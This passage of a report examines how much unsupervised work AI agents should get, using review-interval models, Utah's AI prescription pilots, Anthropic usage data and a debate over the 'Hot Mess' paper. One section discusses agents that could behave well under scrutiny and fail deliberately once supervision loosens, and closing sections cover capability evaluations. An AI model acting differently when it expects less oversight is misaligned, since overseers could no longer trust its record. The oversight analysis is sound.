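ε / (ε + c).

A planner with a 1% error rate at each step and no way to recover will eventually fail. If it also has a 9% chance of recovering at each step after an error, its chance of being in a failed state levels off at 10%.

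Software meets these conditions better than most work, because tests expose many errors and developers can restore an earlier version of the code. Agents in Rahman and colleagues' study recovered from a first mistake far more often in software work than in computer use. An agent that has emailed a customer or made a payment can't simply retry the step, so a check helps only if it happens beforehand.

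## How much unsupervised work should an agent be allowed?

Checking each step lets an agent take on longer tasks, but many tasks have no reliable check for each step. Someone still has to decide how much the agent may do before a person reviews its work. An overseer can set a fixed limit on unsupervised work, loosen supervision as the agent builds a good record, or check only what the agent delivers.

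### Fixed limits

A fixed limit is easy to enforce, and it works even if nobody can predict when the agent will fail. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a very strict limit by default, since the user must approve every action. Utah sets a looser limit in its trials of AI tools that renew prescriptions. A patient may receive only a limited number of refills of each medicine before seeing a clinician, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

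That limit guards against a harm that checks on individual actions would miss. One of the tools, made by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for long-term conditions such as diabetes. In a letter about it, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Every refill could match the original prescription, so a reviewer checking refills one by one would find nothing wrong.

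Task length is only a rough guide to difficulty, so a fixed two-hour limit that is too cautious for merging spreadsheets may be reckless for debugging. Users also loosen strict limits when they can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, though it has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the agent.

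### What a good record allows

A pilot in Utah shows how an AI system can gain autonomy. Nolla Health's system uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from preapproved treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe oral medicines. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages in the pilot, which runs until October 5, 2027.

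| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes to the patient |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions every day, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample every week |

In Utah's clinical pilots, a tool usually moves to lighter review only after reaching a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check its work. The main argument for this approach is that the evidence comes from real work with real patients, and that physicians can correct the earliest mistakes before they reach anyone.

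The numbers are small, however. If physicians found no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be about 3%. After 500 prescriptions without one, it could be 0.6%, and there would be a 61% chance that a harm affecting one patient in 1,000 had not yet appeared. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier use. That figure does not separate harmless differences of opinion from dangerous mistakes, or show whether the patients' skin improved.

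A second gate helps catch systems that pass the first by luck. For Legion Health, another company in the refill trials, the Utah Office of AI Policy requires agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first gate and almost no chance of passing the second.

Such a record supports allowing more work of the same kind. Each acne consultation is a short, separate task, and a mistake with one patient doesn't affect the next patient's treatment, so errors don't compound as they do in a plan. Five hundred good prescriptions are therefore decent evidence about the next thousand, but weak evidence about managing one patient's acne for a year, which requires noticing when a cream stops working or a side effect appears. Since Nolla's system can also issue refills, some of its short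 tasks may turn into long ones of this kind.

Even among short tasks, an agent's record on one kind may not carry over to another. Under the original agreement with Utah, Doctronic's tool moved to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. Utah has since changed the agreement so that each group of medicines needs its own 250.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, complained that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The medical board wanted the Doctronic pilot suspended immediately, partly because the state had not consulted it. The Utah office has since met the board to discuss its concerns about supervision. Sampling gives more protection when the sample is larger. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week, a fault that affected 5% of all prescriptions would have a 64% chance of appearing in the first week's sample, but a fault that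 affected 1% would have only an 18% chance.

### Checking the outcome

The third approach leaves the agent alone until it finishes or something goes wrong. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* uses the phrase "management by exception" for software teams whose agents work through a queue of jobs while people step in only when a job fails. The case for this approach is mostly practical, since approving every step takes longer as tasks grow, and the person who assigned the work usually cares more about the result than how the agent got there.

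This works when checking a result takes much less effort than producing it. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise this way, because people can test and compare it before release. Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it. The checks should also include cases the agent has not seen, because the agents that Cole and colleagues tested did better on the examples they had worked with. Inspecting the result at the end also can't prevent damage the agent does along the way.

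### How long agents run and how often people step in

Most unsupervised runs are still short. In Anthropic's data, the median Claude Code turn (the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops) lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns grew quickly. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The 45-minute figure has fallen somewhat since, perhaps because the number of users doubled.

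Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving steps to watching for trouble, but acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

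Anthropic also studied customers who build their own agents on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Complex work therefore seems to get the least supervision, even though an overlooked failure there could do more damage.

The volume of work makes close attention difficult. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If the agent worked for half of that time in 45-second turns, the user would have 800 turns a week to supervise.

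None of these figures shows how many errors people miss, because the data include interruptions but not the mistakes users failed to stop. Within Anthropic, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. That is better evidence that less intervention was justified, although a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded.

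### Calculating the review interval

More frequent reviews take more of the reviewer's time but reduce how much work the agent has to redo after a failure. As a simple model of this tradeoff, suppose an agent has a constant hazard λ and works for s hours between reviews, each of which takes c hours. The reviewer catches every failure, but only at the review, and the agent then redoes all its work since the previous review.

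A stretch of s hours succeeds with probability e^(−λs), so it takes e^(λs) attempts on average. Each attempt costs s + c hours, and a success produces s hours of progress. The cost per hour of progress is therefore

(1 + c/s) × e^(λs).

The first factor falls as the interval grows, because there are fewer reviews, and the second rises, because each failure destroys more work. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

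s × (s + c) = c/λ.

For an agent with a half-life of eight hours, λ is ln(2)/8, or 0.087 per hour. If each review takes 15 minutes, the best interval between reviews is about 1.6 hours, and each hour of progress takes 1.33 hours. Halving the interval adds about 6% to that time and doubling it adds about 7%, so an overseer who has the interval roughly right gains little by refining it.

Better agents justify longer intervals between reviews, but when reviews are short, the best interval grows only roughly with the square root of the agent's half-life. A tenfold rise in the half-life, from 8 hours to 80, lengthens the best interval from 1.6 hours to 5.2.

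The assumption of a constant hazard matters less here than one might expect. If each review restarts the process, the best interval is 1.4 hours with the falling hazard that Ord now favours (k = 0.6) and 2.2 hours with the rising hazard that Zhao's analysis suggested (k = 2). In both cases, halving the interval still adds about 6%.

The model may also explain a gap that Anthropic noticed. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, yet people seldom let Claude Code run for even 45 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, but still concludes that models could handle more autonomy than they get. Even so, short turns may be sensible when checks are quick, however capable the agent is. With a five-hour half-life and one-minute checks, the best interval between checks is the work a person would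 do in about 20 minutes, which an agent may finish much faster.

### Adding a sharp drop

Now suppose that stretches of up to 1.2 hours succeed as before, but longer ones succeed only a tenth as often. This example is deliberately severe, since average success on realistic work falls much more gradually.

| Hours between reviews | Cost per hour of progress, no drop | Cost with a drop at 1.2 hours |
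|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 0.8 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1.2 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| 1.6 | 1.33 | 13.3 |
| 3.2 | 1.42 | 14.2 |

An overseer who stops the agent 0.4 hours before the drop loses 5% more than necessary, and one who stops it 0.4 hours after the drop loses ten times as much. The drop makes the interval that would otherwise be best one of the worst.

In practice, the overseer won't know exactly where the drop is. Lengthening the interval from 1.2 hours to 1.6 saves less than 1% if there is no drop in between. With a tenfold penalty, the longer interval is worthwhile only if the chance of a drop there is below about 0.1%. Few overseers could be that confident, so they should stay well within the lengths they have tested.

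Setting the interval too long does less harm if the failures are obvious. With 1.6-hour stretches, an agent with no abrupt drop in reliability would fail three in a row only 0.2% of the time, while one working past such a drop would do so 76% of the time. After three straight failures, which waste about five and a half hours in total, the overseer has good reason to shorten the interval.

Shortening the stretch of unsupervised work helps only if a review gives the agent a fresh start. If the agent fails because the codebase is too large or there are too many facts to track, those problems will remain after the review. The overseer then has to give the agent a smaller job with less material, as well as check its work sooner.

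### Missed errors and irreversible actions

The formula assumes a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer instead catches 90% of failures, a 40-hour project reviewed every 1.6 hours has a 31% chance that at least one bad stretch gets through. Reviewing every 0.8 hours lowers this only to 30%, because there are twice as many stretches that could contain an error. Catching 99% of failures would lower it to about 4%. Once reviews are reasonably frequent, making them more thorough helps far more than adding more of them.

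That makes the reviewer's error rate the most useful number, and agreement rates and interruption counts do not provide it. An overseer could measure it by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers find. Shorter stretches of work might also be easier to review carefully, which the calculation leaves out.

Irreversible actions are a separate problem because a later review cannot undo them. With an eight-hour half-life, the agent fails about once per 11 hours of completed work, whether the reviews come every 0.8 hours or every 1.6. Frequent reviews reduce the work lost to each failure but don't prevent many failures. If a failure can send money to the wrong account, someone has to approve the payment before the agent makes it.

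These approvals need not be frequent. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents as irreversible (emailing a customer, for example). If every action had that same chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 would have a 55% chance of including at least one. But irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so some agents could work freely while others need regular approvals. Utah is similarly less willing to allow a clinical pilot when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

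The formula also assumes that a failure is visible at the next review, but agents often keep producing plausible work after going wrong. If a reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing a hidden fault each time, the fault lasts until the second review on average, while the agent builds more work on it. Shorter intervals do help here, because less work depends on the fault by the time someone finds it.

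### Are failures on long tasks random or purposeful?

An agent's good record is a guide to its future work only if it behaves the same way when supervision loosens. An agent that fails through random mistakes should keep roughly the same error rate on similar tasks. One that pursues an unwanted goal might work well while people are checking and badly once they stop.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied which kind of failure is more common. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

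error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question has an error-incoherence of zero, while one that picks a different wrong answer each time has a much higher score.

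The tests covered science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about models' attitudes to safety. The frontier models were Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks usually need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task. Longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, although they scored about as well.

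Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The measure does not distinguish accidental failures from deliberate ones. For the software repairs, the score is based on which automatic tests the agent's code passes. If an agent passes a single test with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is p. An agent that passes 90% of the time therefore has an incoherence of 90% even if every failure is deliberate, and an agent that never passes has an incoherence of zero even if the task is too hard for it.

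RobertM, in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* (2026), similarly objects that failing consistently from lack of ability is different from failing consistently from bad aims. RobertM also disputes the paper's claims about larger models, but accepts that it could fairly have reported more incoherence on longer tasks. Members of the research team replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for safety. They revised their blog post but defended the finding about task length as extremely robust.

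Even that finding may reflect the questions more than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that a short argument can plausibly support only a few of the answers to a question, while a long one can support more of them. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers whichever model produced them. This explanation is reasonable for multiple-choice questions but applies less obviously to software repairs, which have no list of answers to choose from.

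Varied errors can also have several causes. The essay *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes agents that lose track of earlier information, agents that never look for information they need, and agents that have what they need but weigh it badly. It proposes rerunning failed tasks with the relevant information restored just before the decision, or with a prompt to ask for more. If either change fixes the run, the cause was probably missing information. The essay predicts that lost information will be the main cause on long tasks, but it reports no experiment.

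The clearest lesson for an overseer is that retrying can help only when an agent's failures vary between attempts. Suppose an agent passes one of two tests on average. If it passes each half of the time, another attempt may well succeed, but if it always fails the same one, another attempt is useless. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. They add that this is impractical for real-world actions, where an agent usually can't return to the starting point and try again.

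The evidence is too limited to rule out purposeful failure in an agent that works unsupervised for hours. Most of the tests were single questions, and none checked whether a model behaved differently when it expected less scrutiny. Overseers who give an agent more autonomy because of its good record should therefore keep some later reviews unannounced.

### Testing again after each change

A limit applies to a particular model working with particular tools, and the old measurements may no longer hold when either changes. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and that METR's estimate of the 50% horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues reported, a limit set a year ago would be based on a horizon about a tenth as long as today's.

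A newer model can also have a lower limit for a particular job. In Song and Cai's puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed with fewer facts to track than the older GPT-4o-mini did. Tools can raise or lower the limit. Access to a classical planner greatly raised GPT-5.4's scores, but making moves one at a time caused two other models to fail on smaller Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Utah's agreements are similarly cautious, since each covers one named company, one described product and a defined set of tasks.

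Retests should include tasks longer than the overseer plans to allow. An overseer who wants to assign two-hour tasks learns little about the margin for error from tests of one or two hours. An agent with an eight-hour half-life should succeed on 84% of two-hour tasks and 71% of four-hour ones. If it succeeds on only 20% of the four-hour tasks, its success rate may fall steeply not far beyond the proposed limit, and the overseer should test the lengths in between before assigning two-hour tasks.

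The same problem arises in tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, where a low score is reassuring. Suppose a harmful task has 1,000 steps and any error makes the attempt fail.

| Errors per 1,000 steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 61% |

A model that makes four errors per 1,000 steps would have a 69% chance of failing a 1,000-step task on all 20 attempts, so evaluators might well report that it cannot do the task. If its error rate halved twice, it would have a 37% chance of succeeding on each attempt. Those two halvings would take about seven months if error rates halve as quickly as horizons double.

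Better software could close the gap without a new model, as MAKER's voting system did on the Tower of Hanoi. Evaluators can reduce the risk of a misleading score of zero by measuring accuracy on individual steps, testing shorter versions of the task, and giving the model the best tools a determined user could build.
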